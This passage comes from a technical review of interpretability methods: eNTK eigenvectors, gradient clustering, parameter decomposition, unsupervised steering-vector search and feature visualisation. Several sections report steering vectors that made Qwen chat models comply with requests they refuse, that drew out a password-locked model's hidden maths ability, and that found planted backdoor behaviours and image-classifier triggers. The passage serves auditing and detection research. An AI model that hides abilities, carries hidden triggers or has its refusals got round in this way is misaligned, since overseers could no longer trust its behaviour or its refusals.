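Language models need one more shortcut, because they have an output for every token in the vocabulary. Gemma-3-270M, the model Lin studied, has 262,144 tokens but only 640 coordinates in its residual stream. The unembedding matrix U is a fixed linear map, so one can differentiate the 640 final coordinates, weight them by (UᵀU)^½, and get the same non-zero eigenvalues. Each eigenvector holds 640 numbers per input. Lin reduces these to one by arranging them as an N × 640 matrix and scoring each input by its entry in the first left singular vector, which captured most of each eigenvector.

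### Modular addition

Lin's first test used the network with squared hidden units described earlier, trained to add integers a and b modulo 29. It had 512 hidden units and was trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. The eigenvalues of its eNTK formed two blocks of 56, matching the size of two families of 28 waves, with a sharp drop after each block. The first block matched the waves in a and in b, with an overlap of 27.54 out of 28 for a. The second matched the waves in a + b and in a − b, with an overlap of 26.53 for a + b. Random vectors had an overlap of about 1.8. Networks trained modulo 19, 23 and 31 also had two blocks of the expected size.

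The a − b waves cancel at the output, so their presence in the second block is a weakness. The formula for K suggests why they appear there. For the last weight matrix and a single output, g is the same for every input, and K reduces to h·h′, the similarity of the hidden activations. Its eigenvectors are the scores from PCA on the uncentred activations. They show what the hidden layer contains, including the part that doesn't affect the output.

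The first block is also weak evidence of learning, because it is present before training. The input marks a and b by setting one coordinate to 1 for each, so x·x′ is zero unless the two inputs share a or share b. The kernel for the first weight matrix contains x·x′ as a factor. With random weights, the kernel's nonzero entries are roughly equal along each line of constant a or b, and a matrix with that symmetry has waves as eigenvectors whatever the network later learns. By contrast, the second block's overlap with the a + b waves started low and rose during training, fastest at around epoch 75, when accuracy on unseen pairs began its sudden rise from 0% to 100%.

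The second test used a one-layer transformer, also modulo 29, which used only the frequencies k = 1 and k = 12. Lin computed a separate eNTK for each group of weights, since their sizes differed by orders of magnitude. The two frequencies give four waves per family, so the maximum overlap is 4. For the attention weights that carry information between positions and for both MLP matrices, the top five eigenvectors had overlaps of 3.86 to 3.90 with waves that combine a and b separately, such as cos(wa) + cos(wb). For the unembedding, the top five had an overlap of 3.97 with the a + b waves. Difference waves scored at most 0.04 and random vectors at most 0.16. The fifth eigenvector is probably a constant. The eigenvectors therefore matched the right frequencies without difference waves, a clean result that the first network did not give. But for the unembedding and the MLP's output matrix, K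 is again the similarity of activations multiplied by a constant, so uncentred PCA would have found the same eigenvectors.

Four more transformers with other random seeds gave weaker matches:

| Frequencies used | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Overlap with a + b waves, unembedding | Overlap with a + b waves, MLP output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 3.94 of 4 | 2.70 of 4 |
| 4 | 96.9% | 6.41 of 8 | 4.35 of 8 |
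| 3 | 91.9% | 4.26 of 6 | 2.30 of 6 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 4.36 of 8 | 3.43 of 8 |

The match at the unembedding is weaker in the less accurate networks, as one would expect if they had not finished forming the algorithm. The MLP column, which uses the second group of eigenvectors (after those for a and b), is less tidy. In the second network, that group also had an overlap of 2.43 with the difference waves.

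### Grammar in a language model

For Gemma-3-270M, Lin used the 1,024 story passages with grammatical tags described earlier, each 64 tokens long. At each layer, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors for the MLP's output matrix and, for comparison, the top 25 PCA directions of the residual stream. On the held-out half of the passages, the best eigenvector beat the best PCA direction on 13 of 14 properties. Some of the AUROC scores were:

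| Property of the predicted word | eNTK | PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitive verb | 0.9995 | 0.983 |
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Determiner | 0.758 | 0.717 |

The eNTK's average lead over all 14 properties was about 0.03. On three fresh samples of passages, it did better on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 properties, so its advantage is small but fairly consistent.

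It is less clear that the gradients are responsible for it. The kernel for the MLP's output matrix contains the similarity of the MLP's hidden activations, whereas the PCA baseline used the residual stream. PCA on the hidden activations would be a better control, since it would leave the gradients as the main difference.

A high score for a tag also doesn't establish what an eigenvector represents. The 20 passages that score highest on one eigenvector from layer 16 all stop just before an infinitive, after phrases like "started to" and "didn't want to", which fits its tag. Another eigenvector, from layer 15, seems to detect nouns. But in 18 of its top 20 passages, the next word has already appeared in the passage, as when a bear goes back for its arrow and the text stops at "The bear picked up the". The eigenvector may respond specifically to repeated nouns, or children's stories may repeat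 nouns often.

The language model is small, the passages come from very simple stories, and Lin examined one weight matrix at a time. The evidence is all correlational because Lin made no interventions. However, the method works on about 65,000 tokens, which Lin considers too few to train a sparse autoencoder.

### Clustering examples by their gradients

An earlier method sorted predictions into groups by their gradients. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that language models learn a large number of separate skills, which they called quanta, and that larger models do better because they learn more of the rarer ones. To look for these skills, they assumed that two predictions relying on the same part of the network would have similar gradients:

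1. Collect tokens that the model predicts correctly and confidently, with a loss below 0.1 nats.
2. For each, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all parameters and rescale it to length 1.
3. Compute the cosine c between every pair of gradients and convert it to a similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π.
4. Run spectral clustering, a standard algorithm for grouping items by pairwise similarity.

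The matrix of cosines is an eNTK with the loss as its output and every gradient normalised. The normalisation matters because confident predictions have tiny loss gradients.

The researchers applied this to 10,000 tokens with 400 clusters, using a version of Pythia with 19 million non-embedding parameters. Many of the clusters were coherent. One contained numbered sequences in which the model had to produce the next number, so the predicted tokens differed but the rule was the same. Most clusters contained examples with the same predicted token, usually for a consistent reason. Clustering by loss gradients tends to produce such groups because training on any example with a given correct token raises the same logit.

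Clustering puts each token in exactly one group, as if its prediction used a single skill, which Michaud and colleagues considered unrealistic. When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes rather than all at once, which suggests that several skills contribute. They also tested whether cluster sizes follow the power law that their theory predicts. The measured exponent was −1.24 and the predicted one −1.08, but they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theory. They called the method neither very principled nor scalable. Their theory treats skills as independent, but later work cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

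### Splitting the weights into components

A cluster identifies related predictions but not the part of the network that produces them. *Parameter decomposition* is meant to find that part by writing the weights as a sum of components, only a few of which matter for any given input.

The first version, *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), came from Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Each component P_c is a full set of weights for the network, and training adjusts the components as follows:

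1. Push the sum of all components towards the original weights.
2. For each input, backpropagate from the outputs to the weights. The dot product of this gradient with P_c estimates how much removing P_c would change the output.
3. Keep only the components with the largest estimates, run the network on their sum, and train it to give the original output.
4. Penalise the singular values of the components in use, so that each one spans few directions and few layers.

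In the toy model of superposition, W maps five features into two dimensions and has one column per feature, so an input containing only the third feature uses only the third column. APD should therefore find five components, each a matrix with one column of W and zeros elsewhere, whereas a singular value decomposition of W has at most two components. APD found all five with nearly the right directions, but the columns were about 11% too short.

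A harder test used a network that computes xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 inputs with only 50 hidden neurons, so each function has to share neurons with others. APD recovered a component for each function, even when the researchers divided the neurons between two layers. Some components also contained part of a second function, and this happened more often in the two-layer network.

APD doesn't scale, since every component is as large as the network. It also requires the number of active components to be set in advance, and its gradient estimates can be poor, because removing a component is a large change. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces the parts of APD that cause these three problems. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces uvᵀ, called *subcomponents*, and allows more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. A small auxiliary network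 predicts an importance between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input, so SPD uses gradients only for training and not to estimate importance. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, requires the output to stay the same, and penalises high importances.

The random multipliers rule out some false solutions. If two subcomponents cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both have to count as important. The multipliers also rule out a decomposition that has a separate component for every training example and switches on only that one. It would reproduce the outputs perfectly without explaining the network, but it fails when the other components are partly on.

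SPD recovered the toy models almost exactly. In the table, the cosine is between each column of W and its best match among the components, and the length ratio would be 1 for a perfect match.

| Toy network | APD: cosine, length ratio | SPD: cosine, length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.89 | 1.000, 0.99 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.94 | 1.000, 1.01 |
| 5 in 2, with an extra identity matrix | Did not recover the components | 1.000, 0.99 |
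| 40 in 10, with an extra identity matrix | Did not recover the components | 1.000, 1.03 |

SPD also contradicted an earlier APD result for the network with 50 neurons. APD had divided the MLP's output matrix into 100 components, one per function, but SPD found that the matrix acts as a single block of rank 50. The researchers now attribute the APD result to a poor choice for the number of active components. They were unsure beforehand which answer was right, so this matrix did not provide a test with a known answer.

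### Parameter decomposition on language models

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They first trained a two-layer, attention-only model on sequences in which a special token appears twice, the second time at the end, and the model has to output whatever followed the first. To do this, the token after the first special token must attend back to it, and the final token must then attend to the token after the first special token and copy its content. SPD reduced five of the six query, key and value matrices to one subcomponent each, active mostly at the expected positions. The sixth, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, kept 11 subcomponents. The attention pattern in the first layer still differed noticeably from the original model's.

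They then decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing two directions in the first MLP, active on "obe" and "Bryant", made "basketball" much less likely and had little effect on the golf sentence. Suppressing a single direction active on "Woods" did the same for "golf". The model still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so this edit removed the link from athlete to sport but not the link from sport to athlete. Two sentences are very little data for a decomposition, though the researchers also checked the edits on 100 synthetic facts.

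In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its embeddings. Their method, VPD, adds an adversary to SPD, which uses gradient ascent to search for the multipliers that damage the output most, alongside the random ones. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token position. When the researchers made between half and four times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, which are SAE-like dictionaries trained to reproduce an MLP's output, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. This suggests that VPD's subcomponents depend more on the network than on the chosen dictionary size.

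A subcomponent uvᵀ reads the activation along v and writes along u, so, unlike an eigenvector of the eNTK, it gives directions to intervene on. It can also span several attention heads. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing that query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other had little effect.

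The decomposition is still approximate. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With random multipliers on the unimportant subcomponents, the loss rises to 2.84, which the original model reached after 27% of its training compute. Scaling every subcomponent by its importance gives a loss of 2.99, which the original model reached after 9%. The adversary does far more damage, even though it can alter only subcomponents that the method has marked as unimportant. The KL divergence between the original output and the altered one is 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps. The researchers argue that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can combine many negligible effects, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

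How complicated the explanation looks depends strongly on the test. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with probability 0.547. If everything outside the explanation is switched off, 14 subcomponents are enough to produce this answer. Those 14 fail completely when an adversary can switch the others partly on, and the explanation that passes this harder test has 158 subcomponents. Two subcomponents in the MLPs matter most. Removing both from the original model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.046. The model then predicts other closing symbols, so it still closes a bracket but gets the type wrong.

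The researchers also edited the model by hand. In a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", they replaced the output direction with the unembedding direction for "o". The model then completed emoticons as surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed text elsewhere more. The researchers chose this task because a few subcomponents seemed to deal only with emoticons, so most behaviours would probably be harder to edit this way.

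## Searching for perturbations that change what the network does

Adding a vector to a network's activations can change its behaviour without editing its weights. People usually build these *steering vectors* from examples of a concept they have chosen in advance, but they can also find them without labels by searching for the vector that changes later activations most. Because this search uses large perturbations, it can find directions that a derivative misses.

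### Small and large pushes

Suppose that adding θ = (θ₁, θ₂) to an activation changes a later layer by (θ₁, ½θ₂²). The Jacobian at θ = 0 is diag(1, 0), which gives the second direction no importance. A perturbation of length 1 along the first direction changes the later layer by 1, and one along the second changes it by ½. At length 4, the changes are 4 and 8. The second direction has the larger effect at any length above 2.

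Language models also have an *activation plateau* around an ordinary activation, a region where small perturbations have little effect on later layers. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measures the plateau's width by moving one activation towards another in steps and recording when the change at layer 11 passes a fixed threshold. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) connect plateaus to superposition. A network that computes with more features than dimensions has to suppress the small overlaps between features while still responding to the features themselves. If so, a derivative taken on the plateau understates the effect of a larger perturbation.

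### The objective and the search

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add the same vector θ to the residual stream at every token position of an early layer. In its simplest form, their objective is to maximise

Σ ‖a(θ) − a(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R,

where a(θ) is the activation at a later layer and the sum runs over prompts and token positions.

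For very small R, a(θ) − a(0) is approximately Jθ, with a separate Jacobian J for each prompt and position. The objective becomes θᵀ(ΣJᵀJ)θ, so the best θ points along the right singular vector of the stacked Jacobians with the largest singular value. As R grows, second and then higher derivatives start to matter.

The search works as follows:

1. Choose a source layer, a later target layer, a norm R and one or more prompts.
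2. Start from a random vector of norm R.
3. Run the model with the vector added, backpropagate from the objective to θ, take a step uphill and rescale θ to norm R.
4. Repeat until the objective stops rising.
5. To find another vector, start again from a new random vector and keep it perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

For step 3, Mack and Turner use AMSGrad, a variant of the Adam optimiser, because Adam sometimes oscillated and plain gradient ascent was noisy. The search finds only local maxima, but this makes the results more varied. In the two-dimensional example, both axes are local maxima once R exceeds √2, so the starting point determines which one the search returns. Step 5, which is optional, made the results more diverse, especially in larger models, but it also prevents the search from returning two features that overlap.

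The norm of the perturbation, R, has to be chosen by trial and error. If R is too small, the model only rephrases its usual answer, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. In most of the cases Mack and Turner tried, a range of values in between gave fluent text that differed in substance from the usual answer. They suggest keeping R small and using the computation for more restarts, because large norms give more varied but less meaningful behaviours.

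### What a single prompt can reveal

One experiment trained 32 perpendicular vectors on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a single request that the model refuses. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal. Two made the model comply, and two made it treat the request as a question about a game. One of the last two made the model answer questions about taming cats and mining diamonds as if they were about Minecraft, although the training prompt never mentioned Minecraft. It also damaged the model's knowledge. The steered model gave wrong instructions for taming a wolf in the game, although the unsteered model could name the right food.

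In another experiment, the prompt was an arithmetic question that the much smaller Qwen-1.8B answered without intermediate steps. Seven of 32 vectors made the model reason step by step. One of them raised the model's accuracy on similar questions from 11% to 63%, so the vector's effect was not specific to the training prompt.

As a control, Mack and Turner added random vectors of the same norm, which usually changed no more than the wording, though this is their impression and not a measurement. Uniformly random directions are also a weak control, because in GPT-2 they have a much smaller effect than random directions with the same covariance as real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes a stricter baseline, the difference between two real activations.

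Planting a behaviour in a model makes it possible to test the search against a known answer. Mack and Turner trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models to give one of two odd responses when an arithmetic question contained particular numbers. They then ran the search on a question without those numbers. Out of 100 vectors for each model, five produced a planted response in one model and three did in the other. Both responses appeared in both models. However, they tuned the settings by hand and knew what they had planted, whereas an auditor would not know this. They also planted a subtler behaviour, a specific arithmetic error, and no vector they tried produced it.

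### Learning hundreds of directions together

*Deep causal transcoding*, a later version of the method, learns many directions at once. It approximates the change at the later layer, averaged over prompts and positions, by a small network:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ_ℓ α_ℓ σ(v_ℓ·θ) u_ℓ.

Here v_ℓ is a direction at the early layer, u_ℓ is the change it causes at the later layer, α_ℓ is the strength of the effect, and σ is a fixed function. The fit matches the derivatives of the two sides at θ = 0, and R determines how much the higher derivatives count.

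| σ(x) | What the fit amounts to | Which directions it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| x | Singular value decomposition of the averaged Jacobian | Perpendicular ones |
| x² | Decomposition of the tensor of second derivatives | Overlapping ones, if the overlaps are small |
| exp(x) − 1 | Decomposition of the derivatives of every order | Probably overlapping ones, but without a proof |

The running example of three features in a plane, along unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃ at 120°, shows why higher derivatives help. Suppose the later layer has one coordinate for each feature, equal to xᵢ + ½xᵢ² with xᵢ = wᵢ·θ. For a push of length R at an angle φ from w₁, the squared length of the change is

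(3/2)R² + (3/4)R³ cos 3φ + (9/32)R⁴.

The Jacobian captures only the first term, which is the same in every direction. The second term is largest exactly along the three features. At R = 0.1, the change has nearly the same length along a feature (0.126) as midway between two (0.119). At R = 1, the lengths are 1.59 and 1.02. A larger perturbation can therefore separate features in superposition that the Jacobian's singular vectors mix.

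The recommended algorithm for the exponential version starts from approximate singular vectors and repeats two steps about ten times. It makes the v_ℓ perpendicular to one another, then replaces each u_ℓ with Δ(Rv_ℓ) and each v_ℓ with the gradient of u_ℓ·Δ(Rv_ℓ), rescaled to length 1. The final directions need not be perpendicular, because the second step can make them overlap again. Learning 512 vectors from one prompt takes about 30 seconds on one GPU for a model with 7 billion parameters. One chooses R by increasing it until the Jacobian's predictions for random directions are wrong by a set amount.

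One comparison used requests that Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat refuses. It took the vector from each method that did best on a validation set and scored it on new requests by the logit of "Sure" minus the logit of "Sorry". The exponential version scored about 8 and the quadratic version slightly less, while the singular vectors of the exact Jacobian scored about −6. But singular vectors of a Jacobian reduced to 32 random combinations of its outputs came close to the quadratic version. The reduced Jacobian, like the exact one, uses only first derivatives, so higher-order terms cannot fully explain the improvement.

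Another test used a mathematics model trained to hide its ability unless the prompt contained a password. It scored 3% without the password and 65% with it. Of 512 vectors learned from eight questions, the one that did best on 32 other questions raised the score without the password to 23%.

### Eight hundred directions for one behaviour

A vector that makes a model write code may not be the model's own code feature. In a follow-up experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, the experimenter started with a vector that made the model answer in Python, then searched for others that produced the same activations at layer 16 but were perpendicular to the first vector and to one another. The search returned 1,558 vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, on other prompts as well, and that many perpendicular vectors cannot all be the network's own code feature.

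One explanation is that each vector has a small component along a single true code direction d, and the rest of the vector has hardly any effect. For perpendicular vectors, the squared cosines with d add up to at most 1, so 800 equally good vectors could have cosines of at most 1/√800 ≈ 0.035. The original vector had norm 7 and the new ones had norms of around 20, which would give each new vector a component of about 0.7 along d. When the experimenter scaled some of the new vectors down to norm 7, they stopped working, as this explanation predicts.

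The averages at first seemed to contradict it, because the average of the first 20 vectors produced a refusal. But averaging n perpendicular vectors of equal norm divides the norm by √n, which here leaves a norm of about 4.5. When the experimenter multiplied the averages by √n, they produced code again. The results for three other behaviours were less consistent.

Random vectors provide a further test. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.022 with d. If a cosine of 0.035 is enough to make the model write code at norm 20, about one random vector in twenty at that norm should do so too. If almost none do, a single direction does not fully explain the effect.

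| Other explanation | What it predicts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The network stores common concepts many times | Common concepts have more vectors than rare ones | Against: a vector that made the model speak as an alien species also had about 800 counterparts |
| Each vector promotes a different token that is common in code | A lens reads different code tokens from different vectors | Weakened: the idea was meant to explain why averages failed, but rescaled averages work |
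| The vectors exploit activations that never occur in practice | They are absent when the model writes code unaided | Mixed: their norms are unusually large, but they work across prompts |

The layers in between do map the code vectors to very similar activations at layer 16. The search selected the vectors for that property, so the similarity is not an independent explanation.

Starting from a vector built from labelled examples of code and prose would also help. If that vector lies close to d, vectors perpendicular to it should have only a small component along d, so the search should find far fewer of them.

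Removing directions gives different information from adding them. Of the 512 vectors that deep causal transcoding learned for Qwen-1.5-7B-Chat from eight refused requests, 240 made the model comply. Their average absolute cosine with one another was 0.36. The researcher added these vectors to the activations or, in a separate test, prevented the model from writing along them, and measured the same "Sure" minus "Sorry" score:

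| Intervention | Mean score of single vectors | Best single vector | Average of all 240 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 7.85 | 14.19 | 9.80 |
| Removing | −2.39 | 5.94 | 7.30 |

Many single vectors work when added, but removing their average works better than removing any one of them. The researcher suggests that the model uses one primary direction to determine whether to refuse, and that many secondary directions can produce the same outcome when added. A steering result alone therefore shows that a direction can cause a behaviour, but not that the network normally uses it.

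Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument. If Jn = 0, then v and v + n have the same first-order effect, so we cannot tell from the output which one is the feature. When they added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as formality in two models, the trait scores hardly changed, with average standardised differences of 0.12 and 0.13. But in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved the next-token logits nearly as far as the formality vector itself had (40.9 against 43.7), so the vectors were equivalent for the trait but not for the output as a whole. The paper also estimates the size of the ineffective subspace from the variance of activations, which, as with PCA, does not measure effect on the output.

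### Testing whether a direction is special

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim use the shape of the plateau to test whether a network treats a direction differently from its neighbours. They rotate an activation at layer 2 towards a direction, keep its length fixed, and record how far they can go before the change near the end of the model passes a threshold. They then repeat this for mixtures of two directions. If x and y are the components of the push along the two directions, each divided by the push needed along that direction alone, the edge of the plateau is approximately

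xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

With p = 2, the edge is an ellipse in the original units, as it would be for any quadratic response, and it does not single out either direction. With p > 2, a mixture of the two directions requires a larger perturbation than either direction alone.

Directions built from labelled pairs of prompts gave p ≈ 2.3 across six language models. Vectors from Mack and Turner's search and SAE directions gave smaller values, still above 2, while random and PCA directions gave about 2. In a toy model with known features, p was above 2 for the true features and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from them. The effect in language models is small, since at p = 2.3 an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger (2^(1/2 − 1/p) ≈ 1.05). Selection may also explain part of the effect for vectors from the search, though not for the labelled directions, because a local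 maximum of sensitivity is by definition more sensitive than nearby mixtures.

### Adapters that reduce to vectors

A single fixed vector cannot produce a behaviour that requires different changes at different tokens. Mack and Turner therefore also trained *LoRA adapters*, which are low-rank changes to a weight matrix, with the same objective. One adapter made the model answer arithmetic questions in Portuguese, but the mistakes varied from question to question. Mack and Turner thought the adapters generalised less coherently than the vectors.

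More recent work tested how often such adapters reduce to a single direction per layer. The experimenter trained 20 sets of adapters on Qwen1.5-14B, each with an adapter in every layer. The objective pushed the model's output probabilities away from the original ones, while a second term kept its predictions confident to prevent gibberish. The experimenter then used the average difference in activations with and without the adapters as a steering vector, and had another language model describe how the adapters and the steering vector each changed the answers. The similarity between the two sets of descriptions ranged from 0.71 to 0.86.

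Five of the 20 vectors matched their adapters well, and three of these had a clear meaning: asking follow-up questions, preachiness and empathy. Of the other two, one mainly made the model refer to itself as an AI, and the other seemed to add a third character to conversations but produced alliterative, poetic text when subtracted. The experimenter suspects that this last vector combines two features. The fraction of good matches is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated vectors would score, especially since even the worst match scored 0.71.

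*Gradient Atoms* (2026) gets its candidates from training instead, by decomposing the gradients of fine-tuning examples into sparse shared components, some of which also work for steering. Not every behaviour reduces to a vector, however. One of the 20 sets of adapters made the model rude on almost every prompt, but the vector extracted from it did not, despite a similarity score of 0.80.

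## Synthesising inputs that maximise an activation

Adding a vector to an activation shows how the vector's direction affects later layers. Activation maximisation instead searches for an input that strongly activates that direction. Erhan, Bengio and others introduced it in 2009, and it became a standard tool for studying image networks. Most of the evidence about its reliability also concerns image networks and dates from 2020 to 2024.

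### Gradient ascent on the input

Let g(x) be the activation at some layer for input x. The quantity to maximise is f(x) = v·g(x), as in Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. For a single unit, v has a 1 in that unit's place and zeros elsewhere. The survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, gives the procedure:

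1. Choose a unit, a direction v or an output such as the logit of a class.
2. Start from an image x of random noise.
3. Backpropagate from f to the pixels and take a step uphill, replacing x with x + ε∇f(x). The network's parameters stay fixed.
4. Constrain the result, for example by blurring it slightly or by also stepping downhill on a penalty R(x).
5. Repeat until f reaches a chosen level or the steps run out.

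The procedure returns an image for any v, including a random one, so it can only label directions that another method has found. *Probing the Probes* (2025) takes its directions from probes trained on labelled pictures, and *SALVE* (2025) takes them from an SAE. One could also visualise the top eigenvectors of an AGOP.

The inputs found depend on the exact objective. For v = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) has a larger dot product with v than (2, 0) does, but its larger component is perpendicular to v. *Probing the Probes* therefore divides the dot product by the length of the activation, which favours (2, 0). Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for the "hartebeest" output may activate the "impala" output even more, since the two antelopes look alike. Maximising the probability of a class instead of its logit favours features that distinguish that class from the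 others.

### What the constraints put into the picture

Without step 4, the result is usually noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a network classifies as a bell pepper and that no person would recognise as one. Researchers have tried many constraints to prevent this:

| Constraint | How it works | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on extreme pixels | Keeps brightness and colour in an ordinary range | Moderate contrast |
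| Blurring, or a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels (total variation) | Removes fine-grained noise | Smooth surfaces, even if the unit responds to fine texture |
| Random shifts, rotations and rescaling before each step | Removes patterns that work only in one exact position | Patterns that survive small movements |
| Fourier parameterisation | Optimises the waves that add up to the image instead of its pixels, and damps the high frequencies | Broad shapes |
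| Fixed magnitudes (MACO) | Keeps the strength of each wave at its typical value in real images and optimises only the phase, which sets where the wave peaks | The balance of coarse and fine detail found in photographs |
| Generative model | Searches the input codes of a network trained to produce realistic images | Whole objects, backgrounds and lighting |

A two-pixel image shows how a constraint can add structure that the network did not supply. Suppose the unit reads only the first pixel, so f = x₁, and we maximise

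x₁ − ½(x₁² + x₂²) − ½λ(x₁ − x₂)²,

where the last term is a smoothness penalty. With λ = 0, the best image is (1, 0), which correctly leaves the second pixel dark. With λ = 1 it is (0.67, 0.33), and with λ = 10 it is about (0.52, 0.48). Someone who saw only the last image would conclude that the unit responds to both pixels equally.

The same ambiguity affects real pictures. Under the weaker constraints, the image for "bell pepper" contains scattered fragments of pepper. The network may detect only local cues such as shiny green skin, or optimising pixel by pixel may be unable to produce a coherent object. A generative model produces whole peppers, but this doesn't settle the question, because a generator trained on photographs tends to draw whole objects regardless of what the network detects.

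Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that maximising f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the peak of a probability density proportional to exp(f(x))·exp(−λR(x)), so the penalty acts as an assumption about which images are likely. They also show that such assumptions leave considerable freedom in what the image contains. As they increased the influence of a fixed text prompt across four generated images, the content changed substantially, but the images activated an SAE-like feature about equally, at 16.1 to 17.7.

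### Can people predict activations from the images?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether the synthetic images help people predict what a network does. Participants saw reference images for one feature map of Inception V1, an image classifier, then chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate that feature map. The references were either synthetic images or the photographs that activated the feature map most and least.

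In the main experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. When the 23 participants in a second experiment saw only one reference image, accuracy was 65% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Synthetic images are therefore informative, but less so than photographs found by sorting a dataset by activation.

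The photographs had an advantage in this task because the test images came from the same dataset and the same extremes of activation. A participant could match dogs to dogs without knowing which part of a dog the unit responds to. Synthetic images should isolate that part better, and Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a different square in each. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Each of five conditions had 50 crowd workers.

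Accuracy was 60% without references and between 66% and 68% with every kind of reference. Showing five photographs together with four synthetic images did no better than showing either kind alone. Synthetic images did not show the expected advantage, but the task was hard enough that the study could have missed a small one.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task on nine networks, collecting more than 130,000 responses across 767 units. Participants made better predictions from photographs than from synthetic images for every network, including a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes, although synthetic images were more helpful for that network than for an ordinary ResNet-50.

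The researchers then made the task slightly harder on two of the networks. The earlier test images were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the test images came from around the 99th percentile instead, accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and also fell sharply with photographs. An image that shows what activates a unit most may therefore be little help in predicting the unit's response to somewhat less extreme inputs.

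### Finding planted triggers

Synthesis should be most useful for features that are missing from the dataset, because searching the dataset can't reveal them. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark for this case in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier, each of which caused a particular wrong answer. Four were small patches, four were visual styles such as jaguar fur applied to the whole picture, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which tended to make the network label the picture as a cicada.

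The researchers applied nine synthesis methods, two of them new. For each trigger and method, 100 people saw ten visualisations and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. No method reached 50% on average. Visualising the affected class with a Fourier parameterisation gave no compelling evidence of success, but optimising the same objective with a small pattern-generating network was among the more successful methods. The best methods came from research on adversarial attacks and used an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer. No method worked on the style triggers.

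Visualising inner neurons helped less than visualising the output. The researchers chose the ten neurons in the last hidden layer whose activations, when doubled, most raised the affected class's logit. They suggest that a trigger acts through a pattern across many neurons, and that individual neurons also respond to many unrelated things. This is a reason to visualise directions instead of neurons, but the benchmark did not test directions found by other methods.

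This benchmark is also easier than a real search for flaws, because the methods were given the class each trigger produced and participants only had to pick the trigger from a short list. The researchers add that networks learn planted associations unusually strongly, which should make them easier to find than natural ones.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a modified generator method beat the earlier best score of 49%. Entrants also had to guess four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four. One was the generator method. The other measured the network's sensitivity to a list of named concepts and compared it with a clean network's, without making any images.

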